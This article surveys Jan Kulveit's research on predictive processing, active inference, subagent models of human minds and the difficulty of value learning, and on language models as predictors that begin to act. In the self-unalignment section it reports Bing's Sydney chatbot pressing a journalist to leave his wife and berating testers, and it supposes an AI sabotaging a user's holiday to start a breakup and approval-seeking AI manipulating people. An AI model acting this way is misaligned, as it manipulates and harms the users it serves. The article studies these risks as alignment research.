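# Jan Kulveit on predictive processing, active inference and AI alignment

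## Prediction error as a theory of perception, action and goals

Jan Kulveit works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He co-founded and leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) in Prague, which looks for mathematical descriptions of systems that contain both humans and AIs. Before that he was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. Much of his thinking draws on two linked theories in neuroscience, predictive processing and active inference, which he has applied to human minds, language models and groups of agents. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), a post that sets out his picture of the mind, he warned that he had no formal training in neuroscience and might be making basic mistakes.

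### From perception to action

According to predictive processing, the brain constantly runs a generative model, an internal model of the world that it uses to predict what it will sense next. It sends these predictions down towards the senses, and only the prediction error, the mismatch between what it predicted and what it received, travels back up. In cognitive science's older picture of perception, signals travel only upwards. Light hits the receptors in the eye, and the brain processes the signal through successive layers into more and more abstract representations.

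Active inference extends the idea to movement. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Kulveit explained it using the example of picking up a cup of tea. If the brain predicts that the hand will be holding the cup in a few seconds, but the hand is empty, there is an error. The brain can remove the error by dropping the prediction or by making it true, which means moving the hand to pick up the cup. To move the hand, the brain treats holding the cup as given and infers which muscle positions are most likely to go with it. Upper layers supply a rough answer and lower layers fill in the detail, down to how far each muscle fibre should contract. The theory has "inference" in its name because this is the same sort of calculation as working out what each receptor in the eye should register.

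Filan objected that eyes and hands seem to deal with error in opposite ways, and asked why, if all that matters is removing the error, a person wouldn't just look at a photograph of their hand holding the cup. Kulveit replied that a static photograph would clash with the rest of the world model, but that better illusions do work. In the rubber hand experiments, an experimenter strokes a visible fake hand and the subject's own hidden hand at the same time, and people begin to treat the fake one as theirs. He placed the difference between eyes and hands at the edge of the body. If a muscle could not contract and only signaled its own length, the brain would predict that signal like any other sensation. If the muscle could then move a little, it could close the gap between a predicted contraction of 0.75 and an actual one of 0.6, with little change needed in the brain. This is an argument that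 evolution could have built action this way, but it is not evidence that it did.

People often conflate three claims that have very different levels of support. The most modest is that brains predict their sensory input and learn from the errors. Kulveit considers this fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, as does Steven Byrnes, a severe critic of the wider theory. In *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Byrnes accepts that the human cortex, working with the thalamus, has a generative model that it updates on prediction errors. For example, someone who sees a ball fail to bounce will not expect a bounce next time. A bolder claim is that the same machinery also drives action, and Kulveit grants that this divides the field. The widest claim, the free energy principle, comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who started active inference. It extends the account to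 all living things and tries to ground it in physics. Kulveit sympathizes with the wish for a "physics of agency" but suspects that this version may be too ambitious. *A preposterous principle?*, an essay comparing the free energy principle with evolution, describes a more restricted position, on which hypothesis-testing in the brain explains visual illusions, say, but not action, and coexists with many other mechanisms.

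### What the system minimizes

The quantity that active inference says a system minimizes is variational free energy, F:

F = KL(q(s) || p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

Here o is the observation, and s is a hidden state of the world that might have caused it (a cup, or a photograph of a cup). The system's current guess, q(s), gives each possible s a probability. The generative model is p, and p(s|o) is the guess the system would reach if it applied Bayes's rule to that model exactly. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(s) is from p(s|o); it is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The probability of the observation under the model is p(o), and the negative of its natural logarithm, −ln p(o), is usually called surprise. Surprise is large when the observation was unlikely.

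A system can lower the KL term by improving its guess while the observation stays the same, which is perception. It can lower the surprise, −ln p(o), by acting on the world to get observations that are more likely under its model, or by changing the model, which is learning. Because KL is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprise, so lowering F lowers an upper bound on surprise.

Minimizing surprise directly is infeasible for any realistic model, because computing p(o) would mean summing p(s,o) over every state of the world that could have produced the observation. But p(s,o) = p(s|o) × p(o), so F also equals the average of ln q(s) − ln p(s,o) over the system's own guess, q(s), and the system already has both q(s) and p(s,o). *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), by Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues including Friston, defines F in this form with other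 symbols.

In simple cases, F reduces to prediction error weighted by confidence. For example, a body might expect a temperature of 37.0 °C and get a reading of 36.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 as the scatter its model allows. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the part of the surprise that depends on the reading is the squared error divided by twice the variance, or 1.0² / (2 × 0.25) = 2. With a stricter expectation, a standard deviation of 0.25, the same one-degree gap would give 8. The body can reduce the surprise term from 2 to zero by revising its expectation to 36.0 or by warming up to 37.0. Warming by half a degree would reduce it to 0.5.

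### Where goals come from

The formula does not favour getting warm over revising the expectation of warmth. An animal that revised its expectation would predict its temperature accurately but still be hypothermic. Kulveit points out that a bare active inference system would explore a bit to learn where its inputs come from, and otherwise try to make its surroundings more predictable. The dark room problem is the standard illustration of this difficulty. If avoiding prediction error is all that counts, an animal should find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

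Friston's literature deals with this through fixed priors, which are predictions that work as goals because evidence cannot revise them. If evolution has permanently set the expectation of 37.0, the error lasts as long as the body is cold, and only action will remove it. Kulveit finds the name "super unfortunate", since a prior is normally a belief that evidence should change.

His guess, he told Filan, is that evolution managed this by reusing older control systems. Before animals had large brains, they already had systems built from chemicals in the blood and simple circuits that kept important variables in range. Once a general-purpose predictor evolved, signals from the old systems could be fed into it as extra inputs, so evolution didn't have to spell out in neurons what every useful state of the world looks like. DNA has no room to specify a goal like a career, though it probably has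 room for food, mating, bodily integrity and, in social species, status.

The brain has to learn the rest. Someone who lives with a fixed prior on body temperature comes to believe that "when it is ten degrees outside, I have a jacket on". This prediction is mostly correct. When they are at the front door without a jacket, it implies that they are about to pick one up, and they do, so the belief acts as a goal. Such beliefs can become quite abstract and only very indirectly connected to body temperature. Kulveit's example is a person who assumes that the city has shops, would be unhappy if it had none, and ends up preferring capitalism to socialism in some small part because jackets are sold under capitalism. On this account, people want different things largely because they have had different "training data". A child who grows up somewhere violent or unstable, for example, learns different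 expectations about risk. Kulveit also attributes some of the variety to culture and language, and in the 2018 post he treats the systems that track hunger or status as competing sub-agents within one mind.

If the same mechanism handles what people expect and what they want, the two should affect each other, so the theory implies some wishful thinking by default. A person who badly hopes to meet a friend will more easily mistake a stranger's face for the friend's. The temperature example shows one way this could happen. With the expectation fixed and no means of getting warm, a system can still lower its free energy by treating the reading as less reliable. Doubling the standard deviation to 1.0 cuts the error term from 2 to 0.5 and raises the bell curve's normalizing term by only about 0.7, so the total falls.

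### How much of this Kulveit believes

In the comments under *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Kulveit stated his credence in several of the ideas involved. He gave predictive processing, as an account of perception only, 0.95 because it makes testable predictions that fit the data. He gave active inference 0.6 as a basic design mechanism, for weaker reasons. He found the theory beautiful, and he noted that people can run simulations in their heads, which he called "vague introspective evidence". Bounded rationality, meaning decision-making under limits on computation or information, got 0.99 as a key ingredient. He gave only 0.1 to Friston's account of motivation as a complete explanation of goals. That account starts from the fact that a living thing must keep to a limited range of states, as a fish must keep to water. Kulveit therefore offered his own account, already outlined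 in 2018, in which evolution inserts something goal-directed into the predictive machinery.

By 2024 the ranking had not changed. Kulveit compared active inference to physics in the 1920s, when several versions of quantum mechanics were in circulation and it was unclear which were equivalent. He did not take this confusion as strong evidence that the theory was wrong. In 2018 he had attributed most human biases to limited computation, but in the interview he attributed many of them to the mixing of wishes with expectations. Both explanations could be partly right, but a bias that follows from limited computation is no longer evidence for active inference.

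### Objections

The most probing criticism of the 2018 post came from a commenter who saw two possibilities. If extending predictive processing to action yields bold and correct predictions about particular human biases, the theory's trouble with goals might reflect something real about people. If the theory can be extended to action in many ways and nobody knows which is right, the trouble just counts against the theory. The commenter had met several versions of active inference, some with serious problems that resembled no human irrationality. At least one version could exactly reproduce expected-utility planning (choosing the action whose outcomes have the highest average value), so it gave no reason to prefer either formalism for predicting what people do. Kulveit answered that his position lay somewhere between the two possibilities. A reader commenting on *God Help Us, Let's Try To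 Understand Friston On Free Energy* had also found differing versions, after spending days on the literature with a simple gambling problem as a test case. The papers did not all implement the same model, and the free energy principle seemed to this reader "more a design principle than a specific model".

The same critic of the 2018 post thought that active inference handles curiosity badly. One of its central intended predictions is that organisms seek the familiar, but people seem closer to novelty-seeking. The critic cited Ring and Orseau's comparison of two artificial agents, one that seeks knowledge and one that seeks accurate predictions. The accuracy-seeker ends up removing as many sources of novelty as it can, while the knowledge-seeker keeps trying new things forever, which looks much more human.

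Newer mathematics addresses this complaint by giving agents a reason to explore. In Da Costa and colleagues' version, agents choose actions by expected free energy, a related quantity that covers whole courses of action. They show that lowering it raises a lower bound on the sum of expected utility and expected information gain. But the result depends on treating log-probabilities as rewards, which makes the agent look very much like an expected-utility planner with a bonus for learning. That resemblance was the commenter's other complaint.

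Byrnes mainly criticizes the free energy principle as a theory of the whole brain. He argues that it is true by definition of anything that keeps itself intact, including bacteria, so it can't imply anything specific about human brains. Some tautologies are useful, such as Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in physics to conserved quantities and which physicists keep running into even when they try to avoid it. But Byrnes has yet to see a claim about the brain's algorithms that was easier to discuss with free energy than without. He offers a thermostat as a test. Anyone who thinks of it as a feedback controller can work out what happens if the spring sticks, but he bets that someone who thinks of it as "predicting" a constant room temperature will struggle.

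A commenter on the essay replied that the same complaints would also discredit Hamiltonian mechanics, a general and equally abstract way of writing down physics. Byrnes answered that physicists need Hamiltonian mechanics in practice. Radomski and Dołęga (2024), in *Forced Friends*, also reject the comparison between the free energy principle and Hamilton's principle. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) finds problems in the derivations, including technical faults in the original formulation and unacknowledged differences between it and later ones, but does not rule out the general idea. Kulveit could concede most of this argument, since he never relied much on the broadest claim.

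Byrnes's point about learning is harder for Kulveit to answer. When a prediction about the senses fails, the brain receives the correct sensory input a moment later and can use it to correct its model in detail. A failed action does not show the brain which action would have worked, so the brain has to find one by some form of trial and error. That calls for reinforcement learning, which is a different algorithm. Kulveit's muscle example shows how a prediction could become a movement once the brain knows which movement goes with holding a cup, but it does not explain how the brain learns which movements are worth making, which is Byrnes's question. This may not trouble Kulveit much. He told Filan that the equations of active inference can be read as reinforcement learning with extra terms for tracking information, and that his preference for active inference was perhaps aesthetic. A longer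 rebuttal, *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), finds none of the objections both valid and strong, yet calls active inference "doomed" as a general theory of agency, in the same sense as Newtonian mechanics, which remained useful.

In December 2024 Byrnes added that people can want things they don't expect and expect things they don't want. A starving person wants food but may be sure that none is coming. A defender of fixed priors has to say that some part of the brain still "predicts" food, but this is no longer prediction in the sense that a weather forecast is. The June 2026 revision of *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* sharpens this contrast between forecasts and set-points.

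In the discussion under the essay, Byrnes agrees that wishful thinking happens but is struck by how little of it there is. For example, he does not keep opening his wallet expecting to find a wad of cash. He concludes that the brain must update desires and beliefs by separate rules.

Experiments have not settled the matter. Commenters pointed Byrnes to a 2022 study in which Kagan and colleagues connected neurons in a dish to a simulated game of Pong and reported apparent learning within five minutes. One interpretation, which favours active inference, is that the cells learned to return the ball to avoid unpredictable stimulation. Byrnes suspects that the analysis was selective. Even if the learning were real, he would attribute it to the different electrical waveforms of the predictable and unpredictable stimulation, and he doubts that studying neurons in a dish can teach us much about a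 whole brain.

A commenter on *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* proposed a more direct test in 2018. Kulveit had said that the boldest claim he could draw from active inference was that people will act to prove their models right even when this harms them. The commenter thought social life would explain this just as well, because people benefit from being seen to be right, and suggested looking at non-social animals. Experimenters would train an animal to raise its paw as high as it can, giving it false feedback that understates its success, and then switch to true feedback. If the animal is minimizing prediction error, it should first lower its paw to get back the feedback it had come to expect. The commenter admitted that it might also lower its paw because it learns it is doing better than it thought and decides to try less hard.

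## Human minds as competing predictors, and the trouble this makes for value learning

If a learned prediction can work as a goal, working out what a person wants also requires working out what they believe. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (December 2018), Kulveit argued that this is a problem for value learning, in which an AI infers what people want from their behaviour, statements or approval. He trusted the research questions that came out of his model of the mind more than the model's details.

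### How the parts come to compete

When a reader found the model confusing, Kulveit rebuilt it in stages. He started with a hierarchy that only predicts sensory input, then added active inference, and then added fixed priors such as "not being hungry". These priors begin to interfere with one another, and this produces sub-agents, which are parts of the mind that an observer can usefully describe as pursuing something.

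Each sub-agent tracks a variable, predicts its desirable value and signals prediction error when the actual value differs, which creates a need to act. Hunger is a simple variable, while social status is abstract and takes a lot of computation to track. The sub-agents sit inside the layers of the model and respond to their own variables, not to people or objects as such. Kulveit supposes that each one optimizes a utility function, which scores outcomes by how desirable they are. Sub-agents may compete with one another, and some have enough computing power to model their rivals. The conscious self is aware of very little of this, and much of its work is dealing with other people and rationalizing what the whole mind has done.

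Kulveit gave this hypothesis a credence of 0.8, citing evidence from some styles of psychotherapy, from meditation, and from behaviour in which people seem to "defect against themselves". But he gave active inference only 0.6, and the hypothesis can't be more probable than active inference if it requires it. The two figures are therefore consistent only if the 0.8 is conditional on active inference, or if it applies to the looser claim that minds consist of competing goal-directed parts, which is the claim his evidence supports.

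Kulveit acknowledged that this claim is old. He thought psychologists tended to make the parts too much like complete people, which explains humans in terms of more humans. The parts in Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*, by contrast, were often about as simple as logic gates. Kulveit wanted parts of intermediate complexity, placed inside a predictive hierarchy, but he did not think anyone could yet make such a model quantitative and train it on human data.

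### Three premises against value learning

The first premise is that beliefs and motivations cannot be separated, because motivations affect the world only through generative models full of beliefs. Kulveit's example is someone whose model strongly predicts failure and suffering. Such a person may act in ways that cause failure, since this reduces prediction error. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal by assuming that behaviour serves it, so it could lead to the conclusion that the person wants to fail. In unfamiliar situations, a value may also have no definite meaning, because the model behind it no longer applies. For example, someone who wants to stay alive has learned what that means for bodies, but the wish may not settle whether copying their mind onto a computer counts as staying alive.

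Kulveit's second premise is that a whole mind need not maximize any utility function, even if its parts do. Suppose one part of a person wants to finish a report this evening and another wants to rest. Each can cooperate by leaving the other some undisturbed time, or defect by interrupting. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, each part gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Both therefore defect and get 1, and the person spends the evening neither working properly nor resting. Any utility function that rises when both parts do better would be higher if both had cooperated, so the person is not maximizing such a function.

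The restriction to functions of that kind matters because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. A function that gives the highest score to whatever the person actually did would fit the wasted evening perfectly, but it would be useless to an AI meant to help.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that parts that maximize utility have an incentive to merge into a single maximizer. In their example, the two share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Both like pepperoni better than mushroom, but David ranks anchovy above both and John ranks it below both. John therefore vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. No utility function describes the pair, because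 treating each deadlock as a tie would make all three toppings equal, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But they can sign a contract under which each gives up one veto with some probability. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before and pepperoni more often in place of mushroom, so both can expect to gain. They can keep making such deals until their joint preferences fit a utility function.

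Such a contract would also move the two parts in the prisoner's dilemma from (1,1) to (3,3). It requires that the parts can bind themselves and that bargaining does not break down. The pizza argument also assumes that both sides expect the same offers. Broken New Year's resolutions are a reason to doubt that parts of a mind can reliably bind themselves. Kulveit had already acknowledged in 2018 that people would look more like utility maximizers when their parts bargain or trade, or when one part is in control, but he warned that the resulting utility function might not last.

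As a third premise, Kulveit suggests that many individual preferences are really preferences to want what is compatible with the wants of others, based on simulating those others. In a group of five close friends, much of what one person wants may come from guesses about what the other four want. An AI that studied this person alone would have to undo several layers of simulation, so it might learn more easily by observing all five. Even then, it could learn a bad equilibrium, such as a custom that everyone follows only because they think the others like it, and optimize for it.

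### Four meanings of "aligned with a human"

If the parts of a person disagree, "aligned with this person" could mean at least four things. Suppose the person with the unfinished report has an AI assistant. The assistant could align with whatever the person approves of, without asking questions. But approval is the outcome of the internal conflict, so it generally leaves out the losing part, and a deadlocked person may express neither approval nor disapproval.

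The assistant could also ask the person what they want, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where an AI is uncertain about a human's goal and learns it by interacting with them. But "Do you want to let your colleagues down?" and "Aren't you tired?" appeal to different parts of the person. If those parts conflict, the choice of question can decide the answer, which gives the AI a lot of power to manipulate the person. An approval-based assistant can gain the same power if its actions affect which part responds.

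A third option is to align with the whole system, including the process that settles its conflicts, for example by training a large neural network on human data until it predicts what the person would want. One risk is that such a detailed model of a mind could itself be harmed. Another is that some parts may grow faster than others when developers scale the model up, and the balance between them could shift even if they all grow at the same rate.

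Finally, developers could define an aligned assistant as one that tries to do what the person wants it to do, which leaves much of the interpretation to the AI. Kulveit imagined the AI ending up aligned with some part of the mind in a self-consistent way. There may be several such stable outcomes. For example, the part that wants to work and the part that wants to rest could each endorse an assistant that served it. He also found it much less clear how anyone would show that a system was aligned in this sense.

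Designers who train an AI gradually still have to choose between these meanings. Iterated distillation and amplification is a scheme for building stronger AI in small steps, each of which has to preserve alignment. Kulveit thought it could probably carry forward whatever property its designers managed to preserve at each step. Approval is conceptually the easiest property to preserve, but it could lead to a superhuman system that optimizes for approval by manipulating people.

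### Learning from the part that talks

Many alignment proposals deal only with the conscious, narrating part of the mind, which Kulveit calls the "rider", from the metaphor of a rider on an elephant. If this part mainly keeps track of social rules and produces acceptable explanations, an AI that learns from it will mostly learn society's norms and whatever ideas are good at spreading. Kulveit points out that humans are the substrate for these ideas, but not necessarily the best one. He also worries, more speculatively, that a superhuman system trained on these ideas might set off an evolution of ideas that nobody could predict.

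A recent experiment gives some support to the picture of a rationalizing narrator. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a study in which 50 people read pairs of AI responses and picked the better one, the standard task behind reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 200 trials, the experimenters swapped the choice afterwards and collected the participants' justifications. Among people who had not reported a swap, some gave justifications that fitted the response they had rejected, so they were explaining a choice they had never made. Some gave only vague praise. Others gave justifications that fitted their original choice, and they seem to have kept some memory of it without being able to report the swap, as one might expect if separate processes handle choosing and explaining.

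Inattention could explain much of this, since the participants were judging unfamiliar text they had no stake in. They agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset of such comparisons, only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. The study therefore provides little evidence about deeply held values. It also casts more doubt on training AI on people's stated reasons than on training it on their choices, which the participants made before any swap.

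Kulveit turned his worries into research questions. One was inverse game theory, or how to infer what several agents want from the way they interact. Another was what happens when developers copy a conflicted set of human motivations into a machine and then select for consistent behaviour, since one part might take control and eliminate the others. He also asked whether the balance between parts would survive if all of them had more computing power. In 2024 he suggested to Filan that board games could serve as a toy model, where researchers would make the players stronger in a given position and see whether the chances of winning change. Another question was which simplified models of the world a mind with limited energy should use. Outside technical work, he thought people might reduce their own inner conflicts, since it seems safer to align AI with people who are not in conflict with themselves.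 A commenter found the technical questions too vague to carry out. Kulveit replied that they were starting points he could expand, and that work on some had begun.

### The self-unalignment problem

In *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), Kulveit and Rose Hadshar restated the difficulty without the neuroscience. Their toy model of a person has parts with different goals, a shared model of the world, and a mechanism that aggregates what the parts want into actions. Alignment is a relation between an AI and a person, so they ask whether each definition of alignment would count the person as aligned with themselves. They argue that for most existing definitions, the answer is no or unclear.

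An AI that follows the output of the aggregation mechanism may damage the parts. Asked to make someone more productive at work, it might get them to stop caring about friends, family, sports and art. An AI that tries to serve the parts directly may override the person's own way of deciding. In the paper's example, someone asks for help choosing a holiday destination for themselves and their partner. The AI works out that after years of reflection this person would want to break up, so it books somewhere horrible to start a fight. If developers instead train a network to represent everything and then scale it up, either outcome could follow, or something else.

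Their real-life example is a conversation in February 2023 between Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, and the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, code-named Sydney. Over about two hours, the chatbot fantasized about hacking, declared its love for Roose and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Most people took this as plain misalignment, and Roose presumably did want to stay married. But Kulveit and Hadshar suggest that he also wanted a shocking story that his peers would remember, which he got. Microsoft's wishes conflicted too. Its instructions were roughly to avoid causing offence, help the user and be engaging, and a declaration of love meets the last of these. Part of the company probably wanted attention, while another part feared bad publicity.

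This reading of Roose's motives is a guess. He told The Ringer (2023) that he had started after seeing screenshots of other people testing the chatbot's limits, which fits a reporter looking for material. In his column, *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), he said the technology frightened him. A commenter pointed out that Roose had earlier brought up Carl Jung's idea of a hidden "shadow" self and asked the chatbot to play along, so its later claims about repressed feelings were close to what he had requested. But other users had strange conversations too. Fortune (2023) reported that the same week the chatbot insisted to testers that the year was 2022 and told them to change their attitude when they corrected it, and it is hard to think of a hidden wish that this satisfied.

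Kulveit and Hadshar argue that without an explicit rule for handling conflict, almost any behaviour counts as aligned with something. Their example is the chatbot Sydney, though they do not claim that it was smart and aligned. The example supports their argument, but it does not show that conflicting wishes caused the chatbot's behaviour.

One commenter proposed avoiding human values and having an AI follow instructions without causing damage. Kulveit replied that what a person says is already an output of the aggregation mechanism, and that nearly every action carries some risk of damage, so a strict reading would forbid acting at all. Another commenter accepted that a person's preferences, including preferences about preferences, could settle into several stable combinations, but thought many would be fine. Kulveit was less worried about how many such combinations there were than about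 starting a process that nobody understands. He would trust humans who deliberated for thousands of years, but not a series of language models that each decided how to train the next.

The best-known proposal for such a process is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Kulveit and Hadshar think it at least aims at the right problem. Kulveit asked Filan what its equations were, and Filan agreed that it has none. Kulveit also told him that the problem can't be put off until there are AI assistants of roughly human ability, because those assistants may already represent some of a person's wishes more easily than others.

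### What survives without the neuroscience

The main critic of the 2018 post agreed with most of its conclusions but thought that predictive processing did nothing to support them. Kulveit partly conceded this, saying that one need not believe in active inference to ask how sub-agents scale, or believe in sub-agents to study hierarchical models. The second premise requires only that a mind have parts that conflict and cannot make binding deals, and the third only that people adjust their wants to one another.

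The first premise holds up less well. Its weaker form, that behaviour alone doesn't reveal beliefs and desires separately, is already true in standard utility theory, as the critic pointed out by citing the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation. In Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version of decision theory, two different combinations of probability and utility can produce exactly the same preferences. For example, someone might give rain and dry weather a probability of 0.5 each, with utilities of −0.5 for rain and +0.5 for dry weather. Multiplying each probability by (1 + utility) and dividing each utility by the same factor gives rain a probability of 0.25 and a utility of −1, and dry weather a probability of 0.75 and a utility of +1/3. The average utility is still zero, and every preference stays the same. An observer can't tell from the preferences whether this person thinks rain is as likely as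 not and mildly dislikes it, or thinks it less likely and dislikes it more.

Kulveit answered that the rotation is much more limited than the mixing he had in mind and leaves the structure of decisions intact. His stronger claim, that people may bring about a failure they don't want because they predict it, does depend on something like active inference. If Byrnes is right that the brain updates desires and beliefs by separate rules, that claim loses its main support.

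Limited computation does not necessarily make values harder to learn either. The critic mentioned models of bounded rationality in which people choose better options more often, but not always. In a common version, someone who picks tea over coffee 73% of the time has a utility difference of about one unit between them, since ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. A perfect maximizer would always pick tea, so its choices would show that it prefers tea but not by how much. But this inference assumes that a single utility function produces every choice. The record would look the same if a part of the mind that always picks tea were in control 73% of the time and a part that always picks coffee were in control the rest.

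The critic even saw sub-agents as good news, because if a mind is a collection of agents with their own utility functions, an AI needs only a fair way to divide benefits among them. Kulveit and Hadshar regard this as "the hard core of the problem, just renamed". They discuss a theorem by Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several players with different beliefs. If the machine acts so that no player can gain without another losing, it must over time favour the player whose beliefs best predict what it observes. If two players start with equal weight and one assigns each observation twice the probability the other does, the weights are 32 to 1 after five observations. Kulveit and Hadshar find this "somewhat cruel", since a part could lose its influence just because it used its computing power to work out its values instead of modelling the world. The worry does not arise in their own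 toy model, where all the parts share one model of the world. They have a similar doubt about markets, which might favour values that are easy to compute.

A fair division also requires a view about how a mind should treat its parts. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Kulveit contrasts people who run an "internal dictatorship", suppressing many of their motivations, with people whose desires cooperate. He tries to make his own desires cooperate. The critic's proposal also favours cooperation, but it leaves open which parts count and how much weight each should get.

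In the 2018 post, Kulveit also considered the objection that treating people as unified agents is often good enough, perhaps even for alignment. His intuition was that this works in narrow domains, such as trading stocks for money, where people are fairly consistent and hard to exploit. It works much less well when money, free time and friendship are all at stake, because many people trade these at very different rates in different situations. Someone might drive for half an hour to save five dollars, then pay forty to avoid half an hour of cleaning. An AI that inferred the value of this person's time from one choice would badly mispredict the other. But Kulveit expected the parts of a person's mind to agree easily that "it is better not to die a horrible death". The unified model may therefore be enough for an AI that only has to avoid such catastrophes, but an AI that makes everyday trade-offs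 on people's behalf would have to deal with the conflicts between the parts.

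## Language models as predictors that begin to act

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in human-written text. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (April 2023), which Rose Hadshar mostly wrote from Kulveit's ideas, argues that such a model is the same kind of thing as the predictive part of a brain, its generative model. The post responded to the simulator view, popularized by a writer known as Janus, that language models imitate the processes behind their training text and have no goals of their own. Kulveit could find no deep difference between a simulator and a generative model. In this comparison, the next token corresponds to sensory input, and the loss that training reduces corresponds to prediction error.

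The mathematics is simpler for a language model than for a brain. The model gives every possible next token a probability, so training can reduce surprise, −ln p(o), directly instead of reducing free energy as a stand-in.

The simulator view also assumes that the model does not affect the world it predicts. Kulveit told Filan that some people were building safety ideas on this assumption. He thought pure prediction was unstable because a model whose outputs can influence what it learns from should gradually turn into an active inference system.

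### An open loop

Kulveit considered it almost obvious that language models act. People paste the models' outputs into web pages, carry out plans the models have written, connect the models to other software and pick up concepts from them. All of this changes the text that later models learn from. In 2023, models lacked a fast way to learn from the effects of their actions. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov noted in *Predictive Minds* (2023), which develops the same argument, that developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and that little of what the old model had done fed into it. Models could already search the web, and developers could reward them for good answers during training, but models mostly did not learn from what they did after release.

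The paper gives three routes by which this action-perception loop might close, from loosest to tightest:

- Developers train the next model on text that includes the last one's outputs, for example because nobody has filtered them out of the web pages.
- They fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller dataset) on its own conversations with users.
- They update the model continuously, using its outputs and the users' responses as the training signal.

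The loop is tighter when feedback arrives sooner, when each model inherits more of the previous one's weights, and when interactions make up more of the training data. Successive models also have to be similar enough for one to identify with another. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close the loop because customers want models that adapt quickly and work independently.

### What a closed loop should change

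One prediction was that models would develop better self-models, or representations of themselves as causes of events. A system that only receives input does not need one. The paper compares such a system to a person whose only sensory input is a feed from dozens of security cameras. This person could build a good model of the building and still not know which figure on the screens they are. Knowing their own hair colour would help, but they could find out at once by waving a hand. Filan objected that the person could just look for the desk with all the monitors. Kulveit accepted that one can find oneself without acting, but thought the ways of doing so were slower and less reliable.

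The other prediction was that models would make the world more like their predictions. Suppose a model comes up with a very good way to explain a formula. Many people learn it from ChatGPT and repeat it in papers and blogs, so the next training run reinforces the computation that produced it. As an illustration, the model might give the new explanation a probability of 0.8 when only 20% of existing texts use it. Its average surprise at whether a text uses the explanation is then 0.2 × 0.22 + 0.8 × 1.61 ≈ 1.33. If the explanation spreads to 60% of texts, the average falls to 0.78, although the model hasn't changed. Kulveit stressed that this feedback, which moves the model and the world closer to each other, requires no intentions or goals in the usual sense.

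The example shows that such a loop is possible, but not that it is strong. Within a training run the text is fixed, so the training algorithm does not reward a model for having changed it. Selection happens between runs, and only if the next model inherits or rediscovers the same computation. Selection also favours any explanation that spreads, including ones written by humans. The April post labels this part of the argument speculative.

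### Hallucination

The same comparison offers an explanation for why language models state false things as fact. Active inference describes human perception as a hallucination that the senses keep correcting. A person receives that correction from one place at one time, whereas a model's training data resembles overheard conversations that jump every few minutes to another year, speaker and setting. If someone in such a conversation draws a sword and shouts that heretics must die, the next line could come from a history, a fantasy novel or a video game. A brain that had to predict such input would find invented worlds about as real as current affairs. Some hallucination is therefore to be expected from a predictor with so little context.

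Kulveit and colleagues add that a model's own output becomes part of its input, with nothing to distinguish it from the rest. If the model invents an expert, the invented name becomes as much a part of that input as anything the user wrote. They compare this to delusions of control, in which people experience their own movements as caused by someone else. As remedies, they suggest presenting training documents in a more orderly way and marking which text the model wrote.

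Later work suggests that there is some boundary between output and input. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into an answer by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In its next turn, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey repeated the test but also added a representation of bread to the model's activations (its internal numerical state) at a point before the word, the model described the word as intended. It was evidently comparing the word with some trace of what it had been about to write. The ability is unreliable, and weaker in most of the other models Lindsey tested.

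### Objections to the comparison

Giovanni Pezzulo, who wrote a textbook on active inference with Friston and Thomas Parr, argues the opposite with colleagues. They say that living things learn their generative models by acting for a purpose, which grounds what they learn in experience and gives them a sense that things matter. They think a passive model has no such grounding. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this is a difference of degree. A language model has no tangible body, but it interacts with the physical world through its users, and a tighter feedback loop might remove most of the gap. This reply addresses interaction better than it addresses the sense that things matter, which in a living thing depends on needs such as food and warmth.

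Filan argued that the loop was already closed, because a model produces a token, the token joins the context, and the model reads it before producing the next. Kulveit agreed that this closes the loop while the model is running. But the result is like a short-term memory that is never stored, because it doesn't change the weights. The model's deeper concepts come from pretraining, the long first stage of pure text prediction, in which it never acts. Kulveit guessed, while calling it very speculative, that a system trained this way would find it hard to learn causality properly later.

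Filan also pointed out that pretraining supplies nothing like the fixed priors that give an active inference system its goals. Kulveit agreed, and suggested that later training partly fills the gap by fixing the model's beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan doubted that these beliefs are deeply ingrained, since anyone can strip the safety training from a very large model for less than a hundred dollars. Kulveit agreed again, noting that humans have fixed priors from the start of their learning, while developers patch a model after it has learned almost everything.

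In a comment on the April post, Janus proposed giving a model a bias toward believing that everything will turn out well by human standards, and then closing the loop. Janus admitted that this would still require solving the full alignment problem. Kulveit replied that any successful approach would probably share some of these features. He suggested that an aligned AI might care about a person's predictions coming true and have a fixed prior that the person will like the results.

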